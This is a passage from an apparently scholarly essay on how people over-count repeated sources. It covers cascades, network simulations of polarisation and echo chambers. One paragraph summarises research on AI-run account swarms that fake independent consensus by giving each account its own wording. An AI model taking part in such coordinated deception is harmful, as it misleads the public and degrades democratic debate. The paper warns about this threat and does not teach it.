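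| 3. Sources identified first | 14 | 11 |
| 4. Only those who said separate sources were more believable | 20 | 14 |
| 5. Bear sighting | 23 | 4 |

In the first three experiments, one expert cited four times was almost as persuasive as four experts. Participants were good at picking out the experts' names from a list, and the effect remained when those who did badly at this were excluded, so people hadn't simply failed to notice the repetition.

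Experiment 4 suggests, but doesn't establish, that people neglect copying even when they know it matters. Half the participants said separate sources were more believable, 33% saw no difference and 16% preferred a single source. Among those who preferred separate sources, the 6-point gap between the two kinds of consensus wasn't statistically significant, but with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In Experiment 3, too, participants seemed to discount the single source somewhat once the researchers left out the most extreme answers.

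The bear experiment shows that people don't just count articles. Participants understood well that four articles about the one student who saw the bear don't amount to four sightings. With an economic forecast, four journalists or students may all choose the same expert because the expert is good, which would be the sort of vetting Lackey had in mind. Separate economists may also share much of the same data, so four of them provide less evidence than four eyewitnesses. This could justify a smaller gap between the two kinds of consensus, but hardly one as small as 1 or 2 points.

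Later studies have found that people discount copies, but not by much. Alister and colleagues (2025) showed participants fictional social media posts about claims such as "narcissists are more politically engaged." People were slightly more confident when the posts relied on different experts than when they relied on the same one. Only 23% of participants consistently showed this preference, and they accounted for the difference. *Social influence and informational independence* reports that people discounted dependent opinions in one recent study but not in another.

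Explaining how sources reached their conclusions seems to help people tell independent reports from repeated ones. In a 2022 study, Saoirse Connor Desai and colleagues found that independent sources persuaded people more than dependent ones only when the materials strongly emphasised the sources' independence. According to Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"*, the illusion weakened when the researchers told people how the original sources had used evidence to reach their conclusions.

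It is hard to say exactly how far people should discount a repeated expert. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann avoided this problem in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019) by using numbers. Participants estimated a hidden quantity from the signals of four equally accurate computers. They saw computer A's signal directly but saw the other three only through intermediaries, each of which reported the average of A's signal and one of the others.

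Suppose A's signal is 40 and the other three are all 100. The intermediaries each report 70. A participant can work out that the hidden signals must have been 100, and average all four to get 85. A participant who instead averages the figures on the screen (40, 70, 70 and 70) gets 62.5. This counts A's signal in every report, so it gets five-eighths of the total weight instead of a quarter.

Many participants made this mistake, although others fully corrected for the overlap. Most had the mathematical skill to get the right answer, and they did much better when the experimenters drew their attention to the underlying signals. Enke and Zimmermann therefore think the main difficulty is noticing the problem and working out how to approach it. Most everyday cases are harder, since few people explain which parts of their opinion they got from someone else.

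### How sensible people can follow one another into error

People can also rely on too few sources even when nobody makes a reasoning mistake. Economists call this an information cascade. It happens when people make decisions in turn and can see what others chose but not why.

Suppose people arrive one at a time at two neighbouring restaurants, the Anchor and the Bell. One is better, and at the start each is equally likely to be the better one. Each person has a private tip about which is better, and each tip is independently right two times in three. Everyone sees where earlier arrivals went and wants to choose the better restaurant.

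1. Ruth arrives first. She has only her own tip, so she follows it.
2. Sam can infer Ruth's tip from her choice. If his own tip agrees with it, he joins her. If it doesn't, the two tips cancel out, and he follows his own. His choice therefore also reveals his tip.
3. If Ruth and Sam both chose the Anchor, Tara knows that there were two tips for it. Even if her own tip favours the Bell, the odds are still 2 to 1 for the Anchor, so she goes there whatever her tip was.
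4. The next person can't learn anything from Tara's choice, and so is in the same position as Tara was. Everyone from then on goes to the Anchor.

If Ruth and Sam chose differently, their tips cancel out and Tara chooses as if she were first. Each new pair has a 4/9 chance of both being right, a 1/9 chance of both being wrong and a 4/9 chance of disagreeing. A wrong cascade is therefore a quarter as likely as a right one, so the group settles on the worse restaurant one time in five. The chance that no cascade has started after ten people is less than 2%.

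If 101 people had instead shared their tips and gone with the majority, they would have picked the better restaurant more than 99.9% of the time. But each person who joined the cascade kept their tip private. Following their own tip would have helped later arrivals, but they would have done worse themselves.

The result also depends on what people do when the evidence is tied. If Sam tosses a coin whenever his tip conflicts with Ruth's choice, others can infer less about his tip from his choice, and the group settles on the wrong choice two times in seven. People who follow their own tip in a tie are no more likely to be wrong, and others learn more from their choices.

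A cascade is fragile because even a long queue outside the Anchor is only as much evidence as two more tips for the Anchor than for the Bell. Someone who understands this will be only 80% confident in the Anchor, however many people have gone in. A new visitor with a tip for the Bell that is right nine times in ten should therefore go to the Bell, and anyone who knows how good that tip is should reconsider too. If the visitor counted every customer as a separate tip, they would join the queue instead.

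Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested this in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They chose one of two urns at random and didn't tell participants which. One urn held two light balls and one dark, and the other held two dark and one light, so the color of a drawn ball indicated the correct urn two times in three. Each participant saw one ball in private, then announced a guess after hearing the earlier guesses but not seeing the other balls. Correct guesses earned money. When the early guesses agreed strongly enough to make a cascade rational, one formed most of the time, and in some of these cascades participants guessed the wrong urn.

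The experiment shows that people will sensibly abandon their own evidence for that of a group. It is weaker evidence that they understand when further guesses stop adding independent evidence, because someone who simply sided with the majority would usually have made the same guesses. Richardson (2025) describes the evidence on people's vigilance in such situations as mixed, and suggests that people could be warier of cascades because they know that others sometimes follow a group to win approval, against their own better judgement.

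### When opinions come back around

People in a cascade speak only once, but friends and colleagues discuss the same subject repeatedly. Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel (2003) modelled this in *Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Unidimensional Opinions*. The people in their model weigh each other's first opinions sensibly, but in later conversations they treat what they hear as new information, even if it partly repeats what they have already heard.

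Suppose Ines, Jack and Kim make equally reliable estimates of how many people attended a march. Ines says 100,000, while Jack and Kim each say 30,000. The best combined estimate is the average, about 53,000. Ines talks to both Jack and Kim, who never talk to each other.

| | Ines | Jack and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| After one round | 53,000 | 65,000 |
| After two rounds | 61,000 | 59,000 |
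| Eventually | 60,000 | 60,000 |

After one round, Ines has heard all the information, and her estimate is the best available. She should keep it, and Jack and Kim should adopt it. But when she talks to them again, they both say 65,000, and she takes this as new evidence for a higher figure, even though her own original guess makes up half of each estimate.

The three end up agreeing on a figure that is too high because Ines talks to more people than the others do. Her first estimate gets three-sevenths of the weight in the final one, although it was no better than Jack's or Kim's. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a person's influence depends on their connections as well as their accuracy. Ines can have this influence without trying to persuade anyone and without the others thinking she is an expert.

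Ines could avoid the mistake by remembering what she told the others, but this soon becomes impossible in larger groups. Pilditch and colleagues point out that people usually don't know who their sources have been talking to, and that the calculations would quickly become unmanageable even if they did. They also describe a more basic problem. Suppose you hear only from Danny, a friend of Alex and Jessie, that there will be a storm. If Alex and Jessie heard the same forecast, Danny may have realised this and allowed for it, or may have counted it twice. You need to know how he reasons, as well as where his information came from, to judge how much weight to give his report.

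The usual Bayesian diagrams of evidence don't supply that answer. The user has to enter how likely Danny is to predict a storm after each combination of reports, and so must already know the effect of his double counting. Simulations of social networks generally treat all of a person's sources as independent, which avoids this difficulty by assuming that people double count.

### What everybody knows

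Some claims circulate without anyone personally vouching for them. When Andy told Barbara that champagne is expensive, he was reminding her of something that people they know generally accept. Sperber and colleagues argue that in such cases speakers use their authority mainly to vouch that a view is widely held, and much less that it is true. If Barbara disagrees, she contradicts the accepted view as well as Andy.

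Andy can be honest and competent in reporting what people accept even if they are all wrong, so a hearer who asks only whether Andy is trustworthy will miss the problem. Going along with accepted views can also be prudent because it helps people fit in, and many may do so without being firmly committed to them. Someone counting believers can't easily tell these people from those who have looked into the matter.

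Many accepted views have spread from a single source through a long chain of people, each of whom trusted the one before. Even if that trust was reasonable, each person could have introduced an error. Suppose the original source was right 80% of the time, and each of five people passes the claim on correctly nine times in ten and otherwise reverses it. The hearer then receives a correct claim only about 60% of the time. Sperber and colleagues add that claims tend to change unnoticed as they spread, so a good original source may never have said what people now repeat.

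Some claims have no identifiable source, and people accept them and pass them on only because others do. Sperber and colleagues think many reputations are like this. People in a small community can compare a person's reputation with how that person behaves. But in a larger community, a hearer deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar source may know only its reputation, and the people spreading that reputation may know no more.

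People may not be vigilant about such claims. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich have argued that humans evolved a bias towards adopting the majority's behaviour and beliefs. Sperber and colleagues suggest instead that people do check what they hear, but that their vigilance is "short-sighted". They notice when two friends obviously got a story from the same person, but not when thousands of strangers did. The bear experiment fits this suggestion, because the articles made the common witness obvious and people discounted the copies. The economy experiments fit it less well, because people could name the repeated expert and still discounted the repetition very little.

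Someone can also hide the common source to deceive people. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warn that coordinated groups of AI-run accounts could join online communities and make it look as though many ordinary people had come to the same view. Identical posts are fairly easy to catch, but language models can give each account its own wording, history and reasons. By Goldman's reasoning, if all the accounts would make a claim whether or not it was true, their agreement is no evidence for it, however many there are. The paper doesn't measure how many people such accounts have persuaded. But participants in the experiments on consensus often failed to discount a shared source even when every article named it, so there is little reason to be confident that people would discount a hidden one.

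## How judging sources by their claims divides a group

People who count copied reports as independent often end up agreeing on the same mistake. They can also polarise into two camps, each nearly certain the other is wrong. This can happen even if everyone wants only the truth, reasons in the same way and starts with the same opinion. Some bad luck with the early evidence is enough to cause it if people have the apparently sensible habit of trusting others less when they say things that seem false.

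### From bad luck to two camps

Suppose the residents of a village want to know whether a new well is safe to drink from. The well is safe, but the residents start out undecided. Each resident runs tests that are right two-thirds of the time, and expects the others to be right just as often.

1. Chance gives residents different evidence. Asha's first three tests all say the water is safe, so her belief that it is safe rises to 0.89. Ben's all say it is unsafe, so his falls to 0.11. One resident in 27 will be as unlucky as Ben, or about two in a village of 60.
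2. Disagreement lowers trust. When Asha says the water is safe and Ben says it isn't, each moves a little towards the other's view, but each also expects the other to be right less often. Meanwhile, if another friend agrees with Asha, the accuracy she expects of that friend rises from 0.67 to 0.74.
3. Later reports push them apart. After two exchanges, each thinks the other is more often wrong than right. Ben then takes Asha's assurances as evidence that the water is unsafe.

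The table follows the two of them using the Olsson–Angere formulas, with belief and trust stored separately after each exchange.

| Exchanges | Asha's belief that the water is safe | Ben's belief that the water is safe | Accuracy each expects of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
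| 8 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

If Asha and Ben had kept trusting each other as much as they did at first, three exchanges would have brought both their beliefs to 0.5, which is the right answer given that their combined test results are three each way. She and Ben reason identically, so Asha ends up right only because her first tests were right.

People who initially agree can come to disagree if they distrust each other. In 2013 Olsson simulated two people who both leaned towards a claim but expected each other to be right only 38% of the time. Both argued for the claim, and each took the other's argument as evidence against it. One soon came to disbelieve the claim and began arguing against it, which the other took as evidence for it, and they ended up certain of opposite conclusions.

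Olsson found that larger groups whose members all leaned the same way became divided when people distrusted honest colleagues or trusted dishonest ones. His program reported only averages over many groups, so he identified these divisions partly by watching individual groups on screen.

### Simulating a whole network

In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn and colleagues separated the effects of talking to others from those of judging sources by their claims. They simulated groups of 30, 60 and 90 agents as follows:

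- Every agent starts out 50% confident of a single yes-or-no claim.
- At each of 50 steps, an agent has a 10% chance of receiving evidence from the world. This evidence is right 55%, 66% or 75% of the time, depending on the simulation.
- Once an agent is more than 80% sure either way, it has a 25% chance at each step of telling its neighbours.
- Links form a "small-world" network, in which most are local but a few shortcuts keep everyone within a few steps of everyone else. Facebook has a similar structure.
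- Some groups use fixed trust and always assume that a source is right 66% of the time. Others start from about the same figure but use expectation-based updating.
- Each agent has a "shadow" that receives the same evidence from the world but never communicates. Any difference between the two must come from communication.

The researchers ran each combination 100 times. They called a group polarised if at least one member was more than 99.9% sure the claim was true and at least one was more than 99.9% sure it was false.

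| | Fixed trust | Expectation-based updating |
|---|---|---|
| Agents never communicate | No polarisation | Some polarisation |
| Agents communicate | Some polarisation | Most polarisation |

Communication and updating together increased polarisation by more than the sum of their separate effects, and the increase was greater in larger networks. Updating made little difference to accuracy. Communication made beliefs more accurate when the evidence from the world was good, but could make them less accurate when that evidence was poor. Better evidence reduced both error and polarisation.

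Silent agents with fixed trust never polarised, which is not very surprising given how few reports they receive. Such an agent needs 11 more reports on one side than on the other to become 99.9% sure, and it receives only about five in 50 steps. An agent that updates its trust can get there with seven matching reports in a row, because each one after the first also raises its trust. To avoid relying on a cut-off, the researchers also measured the largest gap between neighbouring beliefs in a group, and they found the same pattern.

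Larger networks may split more often partly because they have more places where a small dissenting group can form, and both measures can register a split even if only a few members disagree with everyone else. If every block of 30 agents had a 20% chance of containing such a group, a network of three blocks would have a 49% chance. Hahn and colleagues note that size made no difference to silent agents with fixed trust, but those agents almost never become extreme in a group of any size. The result shows that splits are more common in larger networks when agents communicate, but not necessarily that a larger share of members end up in the minority.

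### Early gains and later costs

One advantage of updating trust is speed. Von Sydow and colleagues followed similar groups of 50 agents step by step, with evidence that was right 66% of the time. After about 20 steps, the communicating agents that updated their trust were closest to the truth on average, followed by communicating agents with fixed trust and then by silent agents. The agents that updated their trust later fell behind those with fixed trust because some groups had settled into lasting camps.

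When the evidence was right 80% or 90% of the time, the average belief of communicating updaters approached the truth fastest. The researchers expect silent agents to overtake both communicating groups in the very long run, though they didn't run the simulation that far. Quick agreement could be worth some risk of error if, say, the question is whether there is a tiger in the forest.

In 2020 Olsson argued that a group can benefit from a process that polarises it. He measured benefit by the members' average belief in the truth. In one of his examples, John gives a true claim a probability of 0.1 and Mary gives it 0.75, for an average of 0.425. A source that Mary trusts and John distrusts keeps asserting the claim until she is almost certain it is true and he is almost certain it is false, which raises the average to about 0.5.

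This depends heavily on the measure. Hahn and colleagues used squared error, which penalises confident mistakes more. By that measure, the same conversation leaves John and Mary worse off, raising their average error from 0.44 to 0.50. A lower average would also do little to help John, or anyone who has to reach a joint decision with him.

### Why trusting people also split

Hahn and colleagues showed that a group can polarise without distrust. Communicating agents with fixed trust also polarised, although these agents always think that a source is more likely to be right than wrong.

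Suppose an agent with fixed trust has only two neighbours, both confident and wrong. Over 100 steps, each neighbour speaks about 25 times, so the agent hears about 50 false reports. It also receives about seven correct reports and three misleading ones from the world. Because it gives every report equal weight, it becomes sure of the falsehood. The neighbours' 50 reports may all come from a few unlucky observations, but the agent treats each report as new evidence, which Hahn and colleagues describe as a kind of double counting.

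An agent with fixed trust can't start to distrust people who disagree with it, so it needs like-minded neighbours to maintain a minority view. This explains why agents with fixed trust polarised somewhat less when the researchers broke up clusters by replacing local links with random ones. Rewiring made no real difference to agents that updated their trust, because once they distrust the people who disagree with them, they can keep their opinion without like-minded neighbours.

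Josefine Pallavicini, Bjørn Hallsson and Klemens Kappel had already found in 2018 that polarisation in Olsson's model doesn't depend on updating trust. As Olsson reports, they simulated 285 kinds of group with different starting opinions and levels of trust. All polarised to some degree, and most polarised completely. When trust wasn't updated, the groups still polarised, but more slowly.

They concluded that the agents weren't fully rational, because when two equally careful people disagree, each should doubt their own investigations as well as the other person, and agents in the model doubt only the other person. Olsson replied that groups also polarise when nobody investigates anything, so doubts about one's own investigations would have no effect there. He attributed the polarisation to expectation-based updating together with the agents' belief that a source might be biased towards falsehood.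 This explains cases like that of John and Mary, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Hahn and colleagues' agents with fixed trust polarise without that updating or that belief.

To test whether double counting was responsible, Pallavicini and her co-authors also prevented agents from speaking again until they had received new evidence from the world. Groups still polarised completely within 30 steps. However, the restriction removes only bare repetition. An agent who has run one new test still announces an opinion based on all its old tests and everything its neighbours have told it, and its listeners still treat the whole opinion as new. Much of the double counting therefore remains, so the result need not contradict Hahn and colleagues.

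Repeated counting can make a group certain even without outside evidence. In another set of simulations, Olsson created 1,000 groups whose members mostly leaned slightly towards a claim and trusted one another. After ten rounds of discussion alone, nearly everyone was almost certain of it. Real groups behave somewhat similarly. For example, moderately pro-feminist women became more strongly pro-feminist after talking together. Psychologists call this "group polarisation", even though the members all move in the same direction. If two such groups started on opposite sides, they would leave a society divided.

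Olsson recognised that it is odd for an agent to become more confident each time a friend repeats an opinion, so he proposed interpreting each message as a new argument. This makes the growing confidence more reasonable, but only as long as people have new arguments and those arguments don't all rest on the same evidence.

If people's opinions partly repeat what they have heard from others, one should be especially careful not to overrate them. *Trust and the value of overconfidence* (Vallinder and Olsson, 2014) found that simulated inquirers were sometimes better off overestimating their own reliability but rarely better off overestimating that of others. One possible reason is that giving extra weight to one's own observations helps offset errors that circulate in the group.

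People who stay silent until they are certain also keep good evidence from others, so silence isn't always the solution. Olsson and Vallinder (2013), in *Norms of assertion and communication in social networks*, found that waiting for certainty worked best when inquiry and communication could go on indefinitely, but a lower standard was better in more realistic cases.

### Scientists who discount their opponents' evidence

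*Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) shows that a scientific community can also divide, even though scientists seem better protected because they can share their data and not only their opinions.

In their model, scientists choose between two actions, such as two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works either slightly more or slightly less often. Each scientist uses whichever treatment seems better, updates on the results and shares them honestly. Without distrust, this would be fairly ordinary learning from experience.

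O'Connor and Weatherall then have scientists treat evidence as less certain when it comes from someone whose beliefs are far from their own. Suppose that accepting a colleague's results outright would raise a sceptic's belief in B from 0.2 to 0.5. The more the two disagree, the smaller the actual increase. Those who favour B keep using it and, if it really is better, become more confident. Their beliefs move further from those of the sceptics, who therefore discount their results even more. The sceptics use A, so they produce no results about B that could change their minds. The community can end up permanently divided, with less accurate beliefs on average.

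These scientists discount everything from a colleague whose beliefs are far from their own, even results that support their own view, so they aren't rejecting results for being unwelcome. O'Connor and Weatherall think discounting by source is easier to justify than confirmation bias, since scientists have to judge the quality of each other's work somehow, but they don't claim it is fully rational.

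Their real-life example is the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Lyme disease is a tick-borne infection that doctors treat with antibiotics. Some doctors believe the infection can persist after a short course and patients then need long-term treatment. They cite studies in which macaques still tested positive after intensive courses. Most doctors attribute the lasting symptoms to earlier damage or other illnesses, and cite randomised trials in which long-term antibiotics didn't help. Both sides treat patients and read the same articles, but mainstream doctors regard their opponents as quacks, while the opponents think industry influences mainstream researchers.

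The case fits the model's outcome, but it doesn't establish the cause. The doctors may distrust each other because they disagree, or for separate reasons, such as the quality of the trials or actual conflicts of interest. A patient can't conclude that the two sides have equally good evidence just because each dismisses the other in much the same way.

### Moving apart on the same evidence

When agents have fixed trust, a given report moves all of them in the same direction, so they diverge only because they hear different reports. But once Ben and Asha stop trusting each other, the same report can move people in opposite directions. A third villager who trusts Asha will become more confident that the water is safe after hearing her, while Ben will become less confident.

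Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known study of beliefs moving in opposite directions in 1979. Their participants, who either supported or opposed the death penalty, each read two invented studies, one concluding that it deterred crime and the other that it didn't. As Hahn and colleagues describe, participants found the study that agreed with them more convincing and noticed flaws more readily in the other. The study that agreed with them also affected their beliefs more, and the two sides were further apart after reading the same mixed evidence.

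Many psychologists have taken this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards the conclusion they want. But a Bayesian who cares only about accuracy would also rate the study that fits their beliefs more highly, because a surprising result is some reason to suspect a bad study. It is harder to explain why the two sides' views moved apart.

They may have trusted the studies differently from the start. Suppose two jurors, Nora and Omar, hear a police report that points to a defendant's guilt and a laboratory report that points to innocence. Nora thinks there is a 70% chance that the police are reliable and a 30% chance that the laboratory is. Omar puts the chances at 30% for the police and 70% for the laboratory. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, if an unreliable source answers at random, the two reports together raise Nora's belief in guilt from 0.6 to 0.82 and lower Omar's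 from 0.4 to 0.18.

Neither juror treated evidence unfairly because it was unwelcome. If Nora had started at 0.2 and Omar at 0.8, the same levels of trust would have brought them closer, to 0.43 and 0.57. Differences in initial trust can therefore divide people or reconcile them, depending on which sources the people holding each opinion trust.

But this probably doesn't explain the death penalty study. The participants had no obvious reason to trust one invented study more than the other before they knew the results. If they trusted both equally, the two conflicting results should have cancelled out and left their beliefs unchanged.

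People who pre-screen adjust their trust in a source before weighing its report, which counts their prior twice. This mistake would produce the observed pattern even in people with no preference for either answer. Suppose a supporter is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime and initially gives each study a 50% chance of being reliable. If the supporter pre-screens both studies, belief in deterrence rises to 90%. An opponent who starts at 20% and does the same falls to 10%.

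Other beliefs can also make opposite reactions reasonable. Olsson cites an example by Alan Jern and colleagues in which two doctors see the same high cholesterol result. That result is most likely if the patient has one disease and low blood sugar, or another disease and high blood sugar. Doctors who disagree about blood sugar may reasonably favour different diagnoses. Participants in the death penalty study could have had comparable disagreements, for example about what most experts believe, but we can't tell from their opposite reactions alone whether they did.

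People do not always move apart in this way. When Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao followed up the study in 1996, only some of their participants did so, and not very often. Hahn and colleagues also note that findings on polarisation vary with whether people report their own change of opinion or researchers measure it directly. The original study gives good reason to think that mixed evidence can move people in opposite directions, but not that it usually does.

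### How well the models describe people

The most important difference between the network models and real groups is that agents in Olsson's model treat their sources as independent. Olsson defended this assumption partly as a useful simplification and partly as what people do by default, and argued that nobody had shown it to distort the results in a particular direction. Hahn and colleagues' explanation suggests that it does, by making agents too confident of whatever their neighbours already think. In experiments by Yousif and colleagues, one expert cited four times was almost as persuasive as four experts, so the assumption is more realistic than it may seem. But people who read about a single bear sighting did discount repeated reports of it, so real groups probably double count less than the agents do.

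The agents also discuss only one claim and never find out whether it is true. Asha and Ben would have other ways to judge each other. If Asha has been right for years about the weather and the price of feed, Ben has a good reason not to dismiss her over what she says about a well.

*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) removes part of this limitation. Its agents hold opinions on many issues and keep a separate estimate of how far to trust each of the other agents. When a trusted agent says something surprising, the listener mainly changes whichever it is less sure of, its opinion or its trust. Groups still divide into camps. When the researchers also gave agents labels unrelated to the issues and made enough of them more tolerant of agents with the same label, the camps could line up with the labels. But no issue is ever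 settled in this model either, so it doesn't test whether checking a source's past claims would keep a group together.

Hahn and colleagues also simplify by having all their agents start with the same trust. This lets them show that identical agents can become divided, but real people get different loyalties and suspicions from their families, jobs and politics. As the two jurors show, such differences can separate people even if no one updates their trust. We therefore can't tell from the simulations how much of an actual division comes from people judging sources by their claims.

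The evidence is stronger for the individual steps than for the process as a whole. Experiments by Collins and colleagues suggest that people lower their trust in a source after a surprising claim, although one replication was inconclusive. Caticha and colleagues found a similar reaction in a language model. They gave it messages that agreed or disagreed with its opinion and measured how its trust in the speaker changed. The change was in the direction their formula predicts in 86% of 712 cases. In a separate test of 550 changes in opinion, the direction matched in 95%. Both tests measured a model's reaction to one speaker, so they don't show that a group of models would polarise.

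Hahn and colleagues suggest that judging sources by their claims could also help explain why people who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others. Someone who finds a conspiracy theory plausible will trust its promoters a little more, and will then take their other theories more seriously. But a general suspicion of official accounts would also explain this pattern, because it would make all such theories appealing from the start.

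Evidence from groups supports the models less well. O'Connor and Weatherall note that discussion tends to bring people closer together. In a classic study of student housing at MIT, students tended to adopt their neighbours' opinions. In some models, almost every group splits completely, so these models probably leave out something that usually holds groups together, such as shared experience or checks on what people say.

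One exception is a field experiment that Hahn and colleagues describe, in which researchers paid Americans to follow a Twitter account that shared messages from the other political side for a month. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but that change wasn't statistically significant. Treating opponents as anti-reliable would produce such a reaction, but so would thinking up counterarguments or feeling that one's own side was under attack. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask participants before and after the month how often they expect the account to be right about checkable facts. If anti-reliability is the cause, people whose views move away from the account's should give answers below 50%.

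## Discredited outsiders and outlets that confirm expectations

Nobody in the simulated groups was trying to divide them. In real life, speakers and publishers can often guess how an audience decides whom to trust, and some exploit this. A leader can teach followers to distrust everyone else, and a newspaper can win its readers' trust by printing what they already expect.

### Missing voices and distrusted voices

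Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes two situations that people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear from some relevant sources. Someone whose friends are all professors of aesthetics, each a reliable source, may learn a lot about new art and nothing about their country's slide into fascism. Bubbles can form by accident, when people get their news from friends they chose for company or when a search engine filters results without the user's knowledge.

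A bubble can also make people overconfident. Someone who believes in the paleo diet might pick advisers because they believe in it too. The advisers' agreement is then little evidence that the diet works, even if each reached that view independently, because they would have agreed either way.

People in an echo chamber hear outsiders but distrust them in advance. Nguyen builds on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of Rush Limbaugh, an American conservative radio host. Limbaugh attacked the mainstream media as a whole and explained opposing views in ways that made anyone who held them seem dishonest. Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a group whose members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders and must share certain core beliefs to belong. Those beliefs include reasons for the difference in trust.

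### How criticism can confirm a leader

Suppose Marta belongs to an online group whose founder recommends a herbal supplement for arthritis. She thinks there is a 60% chance that it works, then hears a doctor call it useless. How much she should change her estimate depends on how likely she thought such criticism was if the supplement works, compared with if it doesn't.

| What Marta expects of doctors | Chance of criticism if it works | Chance of criticism if it is useless | Her belief that it works, after the criticism |
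|---|---|---|---|
| They judge it honestly | 10% | 90% | 14% |
| They attack it either way | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| They attack it if it works, but often ignore it if it is useless | 90% | 45% | 75% |

If Marta is only in a bubble, the first row applies. She had no reason to distrust doctors and hadn't heard from one, so a single conversation changes her mind. The founder can move her to the second row by saying that drug companies pay doctors to attack herbal remedies, and to the third by adding that they do this only to remedies that threaten their profits. The doctor's criticism then makes her more confident in the remedy, and further criticism would strengthen the echo chamber.

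The founder also seems to have made a correct prediction, which may lead Marta to trust the next one. But the prediction was safe, because someone selling a useless supplement can be just as sure that doctors will call it useless. The third row therefore depends on Marta underestimating how often doctors criticise useless remedies.

A conspiracy story can also lead someone to treat many independent critics as a single source, which is the opposite of mistaking copies for independent reports. Suppose Marta is only 10% sure that the supplement is useless, and five doctors who are each right 80% of the time say that it is. If she takes their reports to be independent, she should become 99% sure. If she thinks they all repeat one company's opinion, she should be only 31% sure, even if she considers the company as reliable as any of the doctors.

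Nguyen's real example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory that leading Democrats ran a child trafficking ring from a Washington pizza restaurant. Edgar Welch, a member of an online forum that promoted the theory, entered the restaurant with an assault rifle to investigate. He found no captive children and gave himself up to the police. The forum's members decided that Welch was a paid actor, and took his report as further evidence of the conspiracy.

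### Whether a warning has force of its own

The philosopher Endre Begby calls the leader's tactic "evidential preemption". In 2015, for example, the American television host Bill O'Reilly told viewers that President Obama would blame falling wages on a recession he had inherited, and then gave a different explanation. Begby argues that if hearers have good reason to trust a speaker's claim, they also have good reason to trust the speaker's judgement of the evidence about it. A trusted speaker who mentions the opposing view seems to have already taken it into account, so hearers may reasonably disregard that view when they hear it later.

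Butzer (2024) replies in *Against Evidential Preemption* that the warning itself adds nothing. If you ask a stranger the time and the stranger says "Other people may tell you it is 4 PM" before answering 2 PM, the warning should make you trust that answer less. If a professor of constitutional law warns you that people will disagree with her about a court ruling, you can reasonably discount disagreement you hear in a bar, but you could have done that without the warning. If she says that other constitutional law professors disagree, she has given you evidence against her own view.

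Suppose the professor is right 80% of the time, and her opinion raises your belief from 50% to 80%. Learning that an equally good expert disagrees should bring it back to 50%. If she tells you about the disagreement herself, your belief should fall to 50% then, and hearing the other expert later should not change it.

This seems right about warnings that only predict disagreement, the only kind Butzer considers. Begby also describes warnings that discredit the critics. Those can make a difference, because a claim that drug companies pay doctors is new information about the doctors. But Marta has only the founder's word for that claim, so it can't justify more distrust of doctors than her trust in the founder supports.

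### Whether the members are irrational

Nguyen imagines a teenager whose parents and teachers all belong to an echo chamber. The teenager looks up outside sources, checks their credentials and, relying on beliefs learned at home, rejects them for what seem good reasons. Someone who met the same evidence in a different order might have rejected the echo chamber instead. Nguyen thinks such a person can be blameless, unlike an adult who gives up better sources for the comfort of belonging. Quassim Cassam attributes a fictional 9/11 conspiracy theorist's beliefs to the man's own faults, such as gullibility and prejudice. Nguyen's explanation could be true of some members and Cassam's of others.

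Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, goes further and argues that building an echo chamber can be rational. People need others to inform them and check their reasoning, and must use their existing beliefs to choose whom to rely on. Anyone who believes something on good evidence should expect people who agree to be better informed, other things being equal. If another group disagrees on question after question, its members come to look like "anti-peers", Begby's term for sources that tend to be wrong. Begby thinks staying with a trusted group may be the best protection when many people are trying to mislead.

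In *Echo Chambers*, a survey of the debate, Napolitano explains why this looks circular. Members of a group that denies climate change dismiss scientists' evidence because the scientists accept climate change. Napolitano thinks the defence requires contentious assumptions about how subjective rationality is. Begby's last step also requires the disagreements to be independent. If people disagree with you about guns, immigration and abortion because they follow one party, that is closer to one disagreement than three, and it is weak evidence that they would be wrong about a fourth subject.

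Even if every member reasons well, the group's beliefs can be badly wrong. Begby accepts this and defends only the members' rationality. Jennifer Lackey instead judges these groups by reliability, and argues that a bubble of well-chosen sources can help people with limited time. Alex Worsnip argues that even honest reporters may leave out stories that are awkward for their side, and Napolitano applies this argument to bubbles. A reader needs sources from another side to notice what is missing.

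### How common echo chambers are

Whether researchers find echo chambers depends heavily on what they measure. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covered 129 studies published through 2023. Studies of who connects with whom online tended to find echo chambers, while surveys and studies of what people see tended not to. The review uses one term for both of Nguyen's categories. In 2026 researchers were still proposing definitions of the "filter bubble", which algorithms create, so their results remain difficult to combine.

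Nguyen points out that exposure studies test only for bubbles. James Nelson and James Webster, for example, found that American liberals and conservatives visited the same news sites and spent similar amounts of time there. That is evidence against bubbles but not against echo chambers, because people can regularly visit a site they distrust. Links between like-minded people don't measure distrust either. So there is fair evidence that complete bubbles are uncommon, but much less evidence either way about echo chambers.

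Surveys of trust are more relevant. In a 2002 American survey, nearly 30% of conservatives but under 15% of liberals said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported. Under 20% of conservatives and over 35% of liberals said the same of National Public Radio. Each side preferred a different outlet, but most people on each side had doubts even about the one their side preferred. That doesn't look like the extreme trust in insiders that Nguyen describes, though a smaller group could fit the description without showing up in these averages.

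### Why an outlet might slant its reports

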